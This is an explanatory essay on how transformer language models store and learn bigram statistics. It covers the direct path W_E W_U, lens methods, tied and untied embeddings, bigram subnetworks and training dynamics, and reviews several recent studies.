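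His counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter. Every input ends in Q, so the direct path makes the same contribution each time and can't tell T from F. Skip-trigrams can't either. Let each letter stand for the amount that its presence adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, with Q's contribution included in the amounts for A and B. The four strings would require

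A + C > 0, B + D > 0, A + D < 0, B + C < 0.

The first two sums add up to A + B + C + D, which must be positive, and the last two add up to the same total, which must be negative.

Two attention heads can solve the task because each head's attention weights must sum to 1. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D and predicts T after C and F after D. The second head does the same with A in place of B and the predictions swapped. The connection from C to T is always in the first head's weights, but it has almost no effect in any string that contains B.

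Olah replied that he thought of this as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, which can have a fixed tendency to bind to each other even when a stronger competitor blocks them in practice. Entries of W_E W_U compete in a similar way in the final softmax. The entry for "utions" raises its logit every time the current token is "IN", but the contributions from other paths outweigh it.

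Shlegeris and Olah disagreed more broadly about data. Shlegeris doubted that anyone could understand a parameter's role without knowing the other parameters and the text the model processes. Olah accepted that one needs the training text, or some other standard, to tell a useful connection from a "bug". He worried mainly about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs, because he wanted to know whether models would be safe on inputs unlike their training data. He recalled using only arithmetic problems to study how a language model did arithmetic. He found clear patterns, but on the full range of text the same components were often mainly doing other things.

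The 2026 results support Shlegeris on the meaning of weights and extend his point to W_E W_U, the one table he had been willing to read directly. In a model with no layers, the largest entry in a row is always the top prediction after that token. With one layer added, the largest entry can be an accident, and checking whether it is requires data. A simple first check is to count how often the token pair occurs in the training text.

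Both scores are averages over training text, so they don't refute Olah. An entry of 5 hardly matters if it raises a token's probability from one in 100 million to one in 670,000. But if the token would otherwise have a probability of 1% on an unusual prompt, the same entry would raise it to 60%. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* describes how an attacker can exploit interference by constructing inputs that activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but say they are not fully convinced. Low effectiveness on ordinary text can't settle that question, because it doesn't measure what the entry for "utions" would do on a prompt designed to exploit it.

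## Where do larger models compute their bigram predictions?

GPT-2 can predict "Obama" after "Barack", but its direct path is poorly suited for this. The model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the direct path favors repeating the current token unless the learned weights of the final layer normalization prevent it. The layers therefore probably compute most of what GPT-2 predicts from the current token alone. Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia point mainly to the first MLP layer, although the embeddings already hold much of the information that layer needs.

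### The logit lens at the first layers

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. Most of its examples come from the largest version, which has 48 blocks and a width of 1,600. At the embedding, before any block has run, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the current token itself.

A rough calculation shows why the direct path in a tied model predicts the current token again. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose the model has a width of 768, every embedding has length 1, and any two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Layer normalization scales the current token's vector to a length of about √768, or 27.7. The current token then gets a logit of 27.7, and every other token gets 8.3. With 50,256 other tokens in the vocabulary, the current token still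 gets a probability of 0.9998.

The post applied the lens without the learned weights of the final normalization, so the result describes W_E W_Eᵀ better than it describes GPT-2's actual direct path.

After the first block, the lens distribution already resembles the final prediction more than it resembles the input, and it changes much more smoothly over the remaining blocks. Some of the early guesses look like simple continuations of the last word or two. For example, the guesses after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor", where the text had "oregressive".

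This would fit a first block that replaces each token with a guess about what usually follows it. nostalgebraist considered that explanation but wasn't convinced, because early guesses were nonsense (such as "Garland") about as often as they were sensible.

The jump was also far smaller in an addendum to the post, which measured each layer's divergence from the input. The original plots showed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and each layer's distribution. This is enormous at the embedding, whose distribution gives almost no probability to anything except the current token. The addendum also showed that the first block doesn't simply erase the current token, which often stayed in the top few thousand of 50,257 candidates. Rare words such as "plasma" stayed especially high.

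The logit lens is less useful for other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM as well as GPT-Neo. Implausible predictions at an early layer may mean only that the layer stores its information in directions that W_U doesn't decode.

### The geometry of tied and untied matrices

Tied embeddings are now mostly found in smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. The Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, while those with 8 billion or more are untied. Tying saves the largest share of parameters when the embedding and unembedding matrices make up much of the model. In Pythia 70M, which is untied, these two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters.

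In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared matrices from tied and untied models. Their best pair was a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, which had the same core architecture but used different versions of the training data. They also compared GPT-Neo 2.7B (tied) with Pythia 2.8B (untied). For each pair of matrices, they took the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors and averaged it over tokens, first with the raw vectors and then after fitting the linear map that best turned one matrix into the other.

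| Matrices compared | OLMo, raw | OLMo, after linear map | GPT-Neo/Pythia, raw | GPT-Neo/Pythia, after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied embedding and untied unembedding | 0.012 | 0.574 | −0.001 | 0.518 |
| Untied unembedding and tied matrix | 0.014 | 0.719 | 0.001 | 0.637 |
| Untied embedding and tied matrix | 0.001 | 0.525 | 0.000 | 0.507 |

Raw similarities between different models mean little, because nothing makes two training runs use the same directions for the same thing. Within one untied model, though, W_E and W_U share a residual stream, and their raw similarity of about zero confirms that the direct path has little tendency to repeat the current token. This similarity doesn't measure the off-diagonal entries of W_E W_U, which could still contain good bigrams.

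After the linear map, the tied matrix resembles an unembedding more than an embedding. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output end than from the input end. Scaling up the input-end gradients reduced this bias toward the unembedding, which is good evidence for their explanation.

This hampers the first layers, which must work with vectors shaped for a different purpose. At the embedding, the tuned lens was about 9.2 bits (6.4 nats) from the final output in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits (4.9 nats) in the untied one. Some of the distance in both models comes from missing context, since a lens there receives only the current token. The 1.5-nat gap between the models suggests that a linear map can extract less about the next token from tied embeddings, although the difference in training data may have contributed.

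*Representational Capacity* finds a related difference in how crowded the embeddings are. It measures crowding as the mean cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations, which is 0.21 for the tied Qwen3-4B and 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the models above 0.2 are tied.

By contrast, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that tied matrices had lower cosine similarity than untied ones in small OLMo models. The two findings are compatible because this paper measured the unembedding matrix, while *Representational Capacity* bases its figures on the embedding matrix. A shared matrix can be more crowded than a separate embedding matrix and less crowded than a separate unembedding matrix.

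### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen searched trained models for a small set of weights that would predict the bigram probability P(b given a) with all other weights set to zero. They studied Pythia models with up to a billion parameters and GPT-2 models with up to 774 million.

Trying every possible set would be hopeless, so they used a method called continuous sparsification. It freezes the trained weights and learns one extra number m for each of them. The weight is then multiplied by

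mask = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The factor β grows by 0.1% per training step. If β starts at 1, an m of 0.05 gives a mask of 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps, while an m of −0.05 goes from 0.49 to 0.001. The search therefore begins with adjustable masks and ends with nearly every weight either on or off.

The masks are trained to minimize

cross-entropy with the bigram distribution + λ × average mask value.

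A larger λ turns off more weights. Chang and Bergen tried eight values between 0 and 1,000 on English web text, then compared each subnetwork's surprisal on individual tokens with the surprisal from the bigram table. These are the correlations for each intact model and for its best subnetwork:

| Model | Intact model | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
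| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The correlations stopped improving at roughly 10 million active weights, regardless of model size. This is plausible, since larger models have much the same bigram statistics to reproduce as smaller ones. Far fewer weights were enough to reach nearly the same correlation. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million active weights, or 0.17% of those available to the mask, reached a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 large, 728,000 active weights reached 0.946.

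The first MLP layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the MLP layers together held 82.1% of the subnetwork and the attention layers held 17.9%. Most of the attention weights were in the value and output matrices, which determine what a head outputs. Fewer were in the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens it attends to, as one would expect for a prediction that needs no earlier tokens.

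However, the search favored the first MLP layer even in models with random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest this may be because earlier layers receive larger gradients. If every other layer is switched off, any MLP layer receives only the embedding and could in principle compute the same predictions, so the preference for the first one may partly come from the search. The location of the masks alone is therefore weak evidence about where an intact model computes its bigram predictions.

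### Evidence from the intact models

Chang and Bergen's better evidence comes from the residual stream of the full models, which they recorded for 128,000 tokens in context. At each layer, they fitted one linear map back to the token embeddings and another forward to the stream just before the unembedding. They measured how much each map rotates its input using the angles of the map's eigenvalues, so stretching a vector without turning it counts as zero degrees.

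| GPT-2 large | Median rotation to the embeddings | Median rotation to the final stream |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| After the first block | 56.2° | 46.3° |

The first of GPT-2 large's 36 blocks therefore accounts for about a third of the drop in rotation to the final stream. The direct path applies no rotation, since it multiplies the embedding directly by W_U. In Pythia 160M's bigram subnetwork, the rotation to the final stream similarly falls from 68.5° to 34.5° in the first block. The effect was much weaker in random subnetworks of the same size and layout.

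These measurements fit nostalgebraist's observation that the first block moves the residual stream sharply towards the output. The logit lens's main weakness also affects them less, because a fitted map can detect next-token information in directions that W_U doesn't read. But they cover the block as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of its MLP from that of its attention layer.

Chang and Bergen also removed the bigram subnetworks from the full models. The loss rose sharply, and the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing an equal number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect.

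They also trained masks to imitate the full model instead of the bigram table. The sparsest of these "optimal" subnetworks predicted more like a bigram table than like the full model, presumably because bigram predictions reduce the loss most per weight kept. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights but contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance. Removing either subnetwork did similar damage, even though the optimal one was larger.

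The ablations show that these weights matter a great deal, but the rise in loss doesn't measure how much bigram predictions contribute. Every later layer reads what the first MLP layer writes, so damaging that layer can also ruin predictions that depend mainly on context.

The subnetworks also changed over training. In Pythia 1B, 500,000 active weights could reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Compression was best more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled bigrams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also describes this early bigram-like phase. Later in training, the subnetworks spread to more layers and used more attention weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may partly reuse the original weights for subtler predictions, which would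 make the bigram information harder to isolate.

### Bigram tables from other paths

Chen and colleagues use their jet expansions to extract bigram tables without training a mask or using any text. For every token in the vocabulary, they evaluate paths that avoid attention and record the logits. Their bigram experiments use the direct path and paths through a single MLP layer, and ignore position vectors.

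Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, define the score of b after a as the average over the N chosen paths:

s(a, b) = (1/N) Σ_paths z_path(a, b).

Up to the expansion's constant weights, the terms are

direct path: z(a, b) = LN(e_a) · u_b,

path through MLP layer ℓ: z(a, b) = LN(MLP_ℓ(e_a)) · u_b,

where e_a is the embedding of a, u_b is the unembedding vector of b, and LN is the final normalization. The formula feeds the embedding straight into every MLP layer, even though a late layer normally receives the combined output of all the layers before it.

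The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama and OLMo models. The highest-scoring pair for Llama 2 7B was "more" followed by "than", and its top thousand pairs also included "system" followed by "atically" and "where" followed by "about". But the same list contained "all" followed by "erg", and "from" followed by a Chinese character. Some of these pairs may score high by accident, as happens in the row for "IN".

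Individual MLP layers seemed to specialize in certain continuations. To check this, Chen and colleagues removed a layer and measured the change in the relevant logit.

| Model | MLP layer | Continuation | Change in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1 | "-ly" | −4.19 |
| OLMo 7B | 3 | "-ing" | −0.58 |
| OLMo 7B | 9 | "-'t" | −9.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | "-ing" | −14.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 | "-ing" | −9.69 |

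These current-token predictions depend on layers well beyond the first. This is consistent with Chang and Bergen, who found the largest share of their subnetworks, but never all of it, in the first MLP layer. Removing a layer changes the input to every later layer, so a lower logit doesn't show that the removed layer stored the bigram.

The main limitation is how the method handles nonlinear functions. The bigram tables use its simplest version, which replaces f(x + y) with a weighted average of f(x) and f(y). The earlier example neuron receives 1 from the embedding and −2 from a head, and applies f(x) = max(0, x). Its true output is 0, but the equally weighted average is 0.5. The expansion puts the difference in a remainder, which doesn't necessarily shrink in more elaborate versions of the method.

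The normalization causes a different problem because it makes every path about equally strong. Suppose an MLP layer writes −2 times the current token's embedding, much as the head did in the three-word example. The real model adds this to the embedding and gets −1 times the embedding. The jet expansion normalizes the two vectors separately, which makes them equal and opposite. Their average is zero, so the bigram table shows no prediction even though the model makes a definite one.

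Chen and colleagues report cosine similarities close to 1 between expanded and original logits for jet lenses, which expand the model's computation on actual sentences. The bigram tables leave out attention and most combinations of layers, so this result doesn't show that the tables are accurate.

Such tables can still be useful for comparing two versions of a model. In models fine-tuned on computer code, pairs such as "**" followed by "kwargs", a common expression in Python, rose into the top thousand. The total probability of "toxic" pairs barely changed between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although the chat version scored far better on a standard toxicity test. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the training hid toxic associations without removing them. They may be right, since the chat model did produce toxic text when given sufficiently provocative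 prompts, but the table would also stay the same if the training had worked mainly through attention, which the table doesn't include.

### Neurons that respond to single tokens

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found individual MLP neurons in the OPT models (125 million to 66 billion parameters) that could supply part of a bigram table. Each of these "token detectors" responds almost exclusively to five or fewer tokens, whatever the context. These tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

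An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Voita and colleagues multiplied these vectors by the unembedding to see which tokens they promote. One neuron that detects "weather" promoted "patterns" and "conditions", which are sensible next words, and suppressed "weather". Over 80% of token detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them.

Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information about the current token. In OPT, which ties its embeddings, it would also counteract the direct path's tendency to repeat that token, because subtracting a token's embedding also subtracts its unembedding vector. In an untied model the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a neuron could lower the current token's logit while leaving its embedding largely intact.

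The largest OPT model had 5,351 token detectors, which covered over 10,000 tokens. Each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, and successive layers mostly covered different ones. That is a more even spread across layers than Chang and Bergen found. But counting only neurons that respond to a few tokens leaves out any bigram predictions computed by neurons with broader responses. The two studies also used different models, and their largest models differ in size by a factor of more than 60.

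### What the direct path contributes

Chang and Bergen never masked the embeddings, the unembeddings or the layer normalization parameters. Every subnetwork they found therefore includes the direct path, and turning off all the maskable weights leaves little besides that path. They ran this test on three models and compared it with several other combinations. The figures below are again correlations with bigram surprisal. The GPT-2 small here is a retrained copy, and the subnetworks were found without a sparsity penalty.

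| What remains | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings only (empty mask) | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

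By squared correlation, the direct path explains about 9% of the variance in bigram surprisal in Pythia 160M, 39% in Pythia 1B and 46% in GPT-2 small. The trained subnetworks explain 93% to 97%.

Even these modest figures may overstate the direct path's role. For GPT-2 small, the mask covers 84,934,656 weights, exactly the number in the weight matrices of its twelve blocks, so the search seems to have left out the biases. If the biases stayed on, the "empty" network still adds a fixed score for each token, which could reflect how common that token is. Common tokens also tend to have low surprisal in a bigram table, so a model can get a positive correlation without any information about which tokens follow which.

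A direct path can also have a high correlation despite a very poor loss. For example, a tied direct path might always give 99% of the probability to repeating the current token and divide the rest exactly as the bigram table would. Whenever the next token isn't a repeat, its surprisal would be too high by log 100, or 4.6 nats. Because this error is constant, the correlation over these tokens would be 1. The 0.680 correlation for GPT-2 small is therefore compatible with a direct path that strongly favors repetition and predicts badly by itself.

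The most informative comparison is the linear map, which replaces W_E W_U with W_E A W_U, where A is a d by d matrix. This raises the correlation above 0.9 in two of the three models. The new table has no higher rank than the old one, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the main limit on the direct path in those models. Most of the information needed for bigram predictions is already in the two matrices, but W_E stores it in directions that W_U doesn't map to the right logits.

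A linear map A also avoids the problem with tying. In a tied model, it changes entry (a, b) to e_a A e_bᵀ, which can differ from entry (b, a) when A isn't symmetric. The first MLP layer could apply such a map by adding approximately e_a(A − I) to the embedding e_a, which would leave approximately e_a A in the stream. In Pythia 160M, however, the linear map reached only 0.615, while the subnetwork reached 0.964. That model may need the MLP's nonlinearity. But Chang and Bergen fitted the map to the subnetwork's internal output, so another linear map might do better.

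The results with random layers support the same point about the embeddings more strongly. With trained embeddings, a mask search could find nearly as good a bigram subnetwork among random layer weights as among trained ones. A search over tens or hundreds of millions of weights can evidently build the necessary conversion from almost any set of weights. The existence of a bigram subnetwork therefore shows little about what the layers learned, and the rotation and ablation results are stronger evidence. Chang and Bergen don't claim that models make intermediate bigram predictions in their early layers.

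This evidence suggests that the embeddings in models of up to a billion parameters store much of what the current token implies about the next one, and that the first block does much of the processing that lets W_U turn this information into next-token logits. In an untied model, training could in principle replace W_E with W_E A to put a good bigram table on the direct path, but the attention and MLP layers also use W_E and would all have to adapt to the new embeddings.

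## When in training are bigram statistics learned?

Language models learn bigram statistics very early. The first step of gradient descent moves the direct-path matrix towards them, and the Pythia models went through a stage of bigram-like prediction within the first 300 of their 143,000 training steps. The matrix at that point is closer to a table of pair frequencies than to the log-probabilities of the final optimum.

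### The first gradient step

Take a zero-layer model whose V by V table can hold any values, and start with every entry at zero. The softmax then gives each next token a probability of 1/V. The slope of the loss for entry (a, b) is P(a) × [Q(b | a) − P(b | a)], so one step with learning rate η sets the entry to

η P(a) × [P(b | a) − 1/V].

P(a) P(b | a) is the pair's share of the text, so the first step fills the table with pair frequencies, apart from a small correction that makes every row add up to zero. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and "same" follows it 1% of the time, while "Barack" makes up 0.001% and "Obama" follows it 98% of the time.

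| Pair | Entry after one step, divided by η | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "the same" | 0.0005 | −4.61 |
| "Barack Obama" | 0.00001 | −0.02 |

The entry for "same" grows about 50 times as fast as the one for "Obama", although "Obama" is far more predictable. Within each row, though, the entries are in the right order after one step, because P(a) and 1/V are the same for all of them. So the most likely next token has the highest score in every row, but the probabilities are still almost uniform.

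The model learns overall word frequencies even sooner if it also adds the same trainable row of scores after every token. The first training step sets that row's entry for b to η[P(b) − 1/V]. This shared row learns faster because training updates it at every position in the text, and updates the row for "Barack" only where "Barack" occurs.

Real models store two narrow matrices instead of the table. Let G be the table with entries P(a)[P(b | a) − 1/V], and let the starting weights be small enough that the predictions are nearly uniform. One step adds η G W_Uᵀ to W_E and η W_Eᵀ G to W_U, so their product changes by about

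η (G W_Uᵀ W_U + W_E W_Eᵀ G),

leaving out a term in η². If the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², then W_Uᵀ W_U and W_E W_Eᵀ both equal dσ² times the identity matrix on average. The average change is 2ηdσ² G, the same table on a different scale. Smaller starting weights make the first steps slower, and if both matrices started at exactly zero, neither would ever move.

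In any single training run, the random starting vectors also overlap, typically by about 1/√d of their squared length, or 3.6% at a width of 768. Each token therefore picks up a small part of every other token's update. This has little effect on the rows for common tokens, but early in training the rows for rare tokens contain a lot of noise from the common ones. In the example above, the entry for "same" after "Barack" changes by about as much as the entry for "Obama", up or down at random, because "the same" is so common.

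Tied embeddings add a further distortion by making the average change proportional to G + Gᵀ, so the first step raises the entry for "of" after "the" as much as the entry for "the" after "of".

### Adding attention layers

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, prove a similar result for transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. In their architecture, the residual stream has one entry per token in the vocabulary and starts as the current token's one-hot vector. There is no embedding matrix to learn, so the V by V output matrix, W_O, is itself the direct-path matrix. If training starts from sufficiently small random weights, then after s steps

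‖W_O − sηG‖ ≤ 3s²η²,

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. To a first approximation, W_O is just s copies of the first step.

The other weights grow more slowly. The leading term is proportional to η² for the value matrices, which determine what attention writes to the stream, and to η⁴ for the weights that determine the attention pattern. When all weights start at zero, an attention layer's output can't affect the loss until W_O is nonzero, and its attention pattern has no effect until its value matrix is nonzero too. So W_O changes on the first step, the value matrices on the second and the attention patterns on the third. Bigrams are learned first because only the direct path needs just one trained matrix.

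The theorem covers a very short stretch of training. The number of steps s times the learning rate η must be at most 5/(8√T) and at most 1/(12L), where T is the length of the text and L is the number of layers. Im and colleagues tested the theorem on a three-layer model with T = 200 and η = 0.005, for which these limits allow only five steps.

The trained weights matched the predicted ones for much longer than that. They trained the model on TinyStories, restricted to its 3,000 most common words, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. For W_O it stayed above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data, or about 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity for every type of weight was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats.

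I would read these figures as strong evidence about common pairs only.

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest entries, which belong to the most frequent pairs, so a wrong entry for "Obama" after "Barack" would barely change it. A loss of 5.35 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 210 words, so even the end of the run was an early stage of learning.

Im and colleagues also removed the predicted component from each matrix in the model trained at the higher rate. Removing it from W_O raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29 nats, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from one value matrix raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, and removing it from one layer's attention weights raised the loss by at most 0.012. The large effect for W_O doesn't measure the direct path alone, because all attention output also passes through W_O.

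In Pythia 1.4B, the similarities between tokens at each layer agreed strongly with the theory's predictions early in training. The agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. This supports the general theory but doesn't test W_E W_U in that model.

### Rare words and the choice of optimizer

Each row's slope is proportional to P(a), so plain gradient descent learns the rows for rare tokens very slowly. Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how slowly in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, assuming that word frequencies follow Zipf's law (the kth most common word has frequency proportional to 1/k). Their model is a full V by V table trained with squared error, so its best entries are the probabilities P(b | a) themselves.

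On each step, the error in row a shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηP(a). Kunstner and Bach set the learning rate η to 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. Under Zipf's law, the factor for the kth most common token is then 1 − 1/k, so the error for the 10,000th token takes about 10,000 steps to fall by 63%. Zipf's law also implies that rare tokens together make up too much of the text to ignore.

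They compared this with sign descent, which moves every entry by the same amount and uses only the sign of the slope. Sign descent is a simplified stand-in for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Applying their equations to GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 gives roughly these numbers of steps:

| Avoidable error removed | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 90% | 5,600 | 250 |
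| 99% | 36,000 | 870 |

The figures for sign descent assume the best step size for each length of training. In general, the number of steps needed to reduce the error to a small fraction ε of its initial value grows as V^(1−ε) for gradient descent and as √V for sign descent. On real bigram counts from OpenWebText, with a vocabulary of 32,000, both methods came close to these predictions. If word frequencies fell off much faster than Zipf's law predicts, gradient descent would no longer slow down as the vocabulary grew, and sign descent would lose its advantage.

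The optimizer therefore affects the early direct-path matrix. With cross-entropy loss, the first step of sign descent raises the entry for tokens a and b by η if P(b | a) is above 1/V and lowers it by η if P(b | a) is below 1/V, however rare token a is. The entry for "Obama" after "Barack" would start growing as fast as the entry for "same" after "the". Im and colleagues ran their small-model experiments with plain gradient descent, so the close match they found to pair frequencies may not hold for models trained with Adam. Adam on ordinary batches probably falls between gradient descent and sign descent, since a rare token's row gets new information only when the token appears. Kunstner and Bach's analysis doesn't cover cross-entropy loss or tables formed by multiplying two narrow matrices, so the step counts suggest the size of the effect but don't predict how many steps W_E W_U would need.

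### What the embeddings learn first

Im and colleagues' small model had no embedding matrix to train. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) studied models that did, using small starting weights. They found that embeddings first reflect how each token relates to the target on its own, and only later how it relates to the target in combination with one, two or more context tokens.

Their explanation is similar to the one for attention layers. The part of an embedding's gradient that involves m context tokens contains m extra embedding factors. If the starting weights are typically of size d^(−γ), with γ above 1/2, that part is smaller by a factor of about d^(−mγ). At a width of 100 with γ = 1, each additional context token makes it 100 times smaller. This reduction disappears as the embeddings grow.

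One of their tests used sequences made of a fixed token and two varying ones, with targets drawn at random from a chosen distribution. After a short period of training, the softmax of the fixed token's row of W_E W_U (its embedding times the unembedding) closely matched that distribution, whether it was uniform, normal, Poisson or exponential. The row matched even though it was not a direct path in this model, which applied a nonlinear function between the two matrices.

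Learning in this order doesn't always help. When the task was to add two numbers, each number alone gave information about the sum, and the embeddings quickly settled into numerical order. In modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, every number had the same distribution of answers. At first the embeddings all pointed in almost the same direction, and the model learned nothing useful. It solved the task only later, once the embeddings had formed a ring.

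Yao and colleagues extend the analysis to attention and to the training of a real language model. But their explanation depends on small starting weights, so there is less reason to expect this order of learning in a model that starts with larger ones.

### Unigram and bigram phases

Earlier studies had found much the same order in the predictions of whole models. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers, modelled on GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained each model for a million steps and saved about 200 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from the unigram and bigram distributions.

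All four models first approached the unigram distribution. The surprisal of "lollipop" moved towards its unigram value even though that value was worse than chance. During this phase the models also got closer to the bigram distribution, mostly because the two distributions overlap. For the models that read left to right, the gap to the bigram distribution was then roughly 3.86 bits, which is the average divergence between the bigram and unigram distributions. The models then moved away from the unigram distribution while still approaching the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too.

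Chang and Bergen argued that transformers have no architectural reason to favor adjacent tokens, since they get position information only from vectors added at the start. That is fair for BERT, which needs attention to get information about a masked word's neighbors. But GPT-2 predicts the next token from a residual stream that already contains the current one, so it can learn bigrams without attention. The LSTMs also went through a bigram phase, even though they predicted from the output of stacked recurrent layers and had no direct path. The phase is therefore not in itself evidence that a model stores bigrams in W_E W_U.

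In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured when these phases occur in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated artificial texts from the unigram and bigram statistics of Pythia's training data and measured each checkpoint's loss on them. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram texts and then on the bigram texts. It rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so the low points came after roughly 130 to 500 million tokens.

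More recently, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* confirmed the pattern beyond transformers. Its 1,418 checkpoints include some from Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that don't use standard attention. In every model, the correlation with word statistics peaked first for single words, then for pairs, then for longer sequences. When the single-word correlation peaked, word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity of meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities.

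Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, suggest why training can stall at such stages. In their task, the statistics change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to count them in context. They prove that solutions using too few preceding tokens are nearly stationary, meaning that the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The same principle applies to an ordinary bigram table. If a model predicts P(b | a) perfectly, and small changes to its weights alter the predictions only through the current token, the gradient is zero. Training can continue once some weights respond to earlier tokens, as the value matrices in Im and colleagues' model do from the second step.

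### Leaving the bigram phase without losing the table

A model may still contain a bigram table after its predictions diverge from one. In an earlier example, a head added 2 to the logit of b in half the contexts and subtracted 2 in the other half, which raised the best direct-path logit difference in favor of b from 1.39 to 2.45. As such a head develops, the model's average divergence from the bigram table rises from zero to 0.24 nats, but its average prediction still matches the table.

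The late fall in loss that Belrose and colleagues observed is good evidence that larger models keep their bigram statistics. After training step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss on bigram texts began to decrease over the course of each text, so the model was using information from the text. But a text of about 2,000 tokens is far too short for a model to learn which of 50,000 tokens follow which. More likely, the model detects that only the preceding token matters and uses bigram statistics already stored in its weights. In smaller models, the loss on these texts eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that later learning overwrites the early statistics in models with little spare capacity.

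Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Chang and Bergen later found bigram subnetworks long after the bigram phase, and the study of 1,418 checkpoints found that mature models still give common words too much probability relative to five-word statistics. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that unigram log-probability was the easiest of the word statistics to decode from two models' activations at step 143,000. The part of the bigram log-probability that goes beyond word frequency was much harder to decode, so a probe that recovers log P(b | a) may be recovering mostly log P(b).

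None of these studies followed W_E W_U through the training of a large model. The direct path may learn bigram statistics first and the first MLP layer take over that role later, or both may learn them together from the start. Computing the direct path's loss on corpus bigrams at each of Pythia's saved checkpoints would be an easy way to find out.

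## How does the direct path serve as a baseline for contextual circuits?

To measure what an induction head or any other contextual circuit contributes, you need to know what the model would have predicted without the context. W_E W_U is only a partial baseline for this. It doesn't depend on earlier tokens, but subtracting it from the logits leaves the contributions of every layer, and some of those also depend only on the current token.

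### Five baselines for one prediction

When you are comparing two candidate tokens, b and b′, you can use direct logit attribution to split the difference between their logits. A component that writes the vector c to the residual stream contributes

c · (u_b − u_b′) / σ,

where u_b is the column of W_U for b and σ is the frozen scale of the final layer normalization. As Chen and colleagues note in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, you don't need to subtract the average unembedding vector here, because anything that raises every logit equally cancels.

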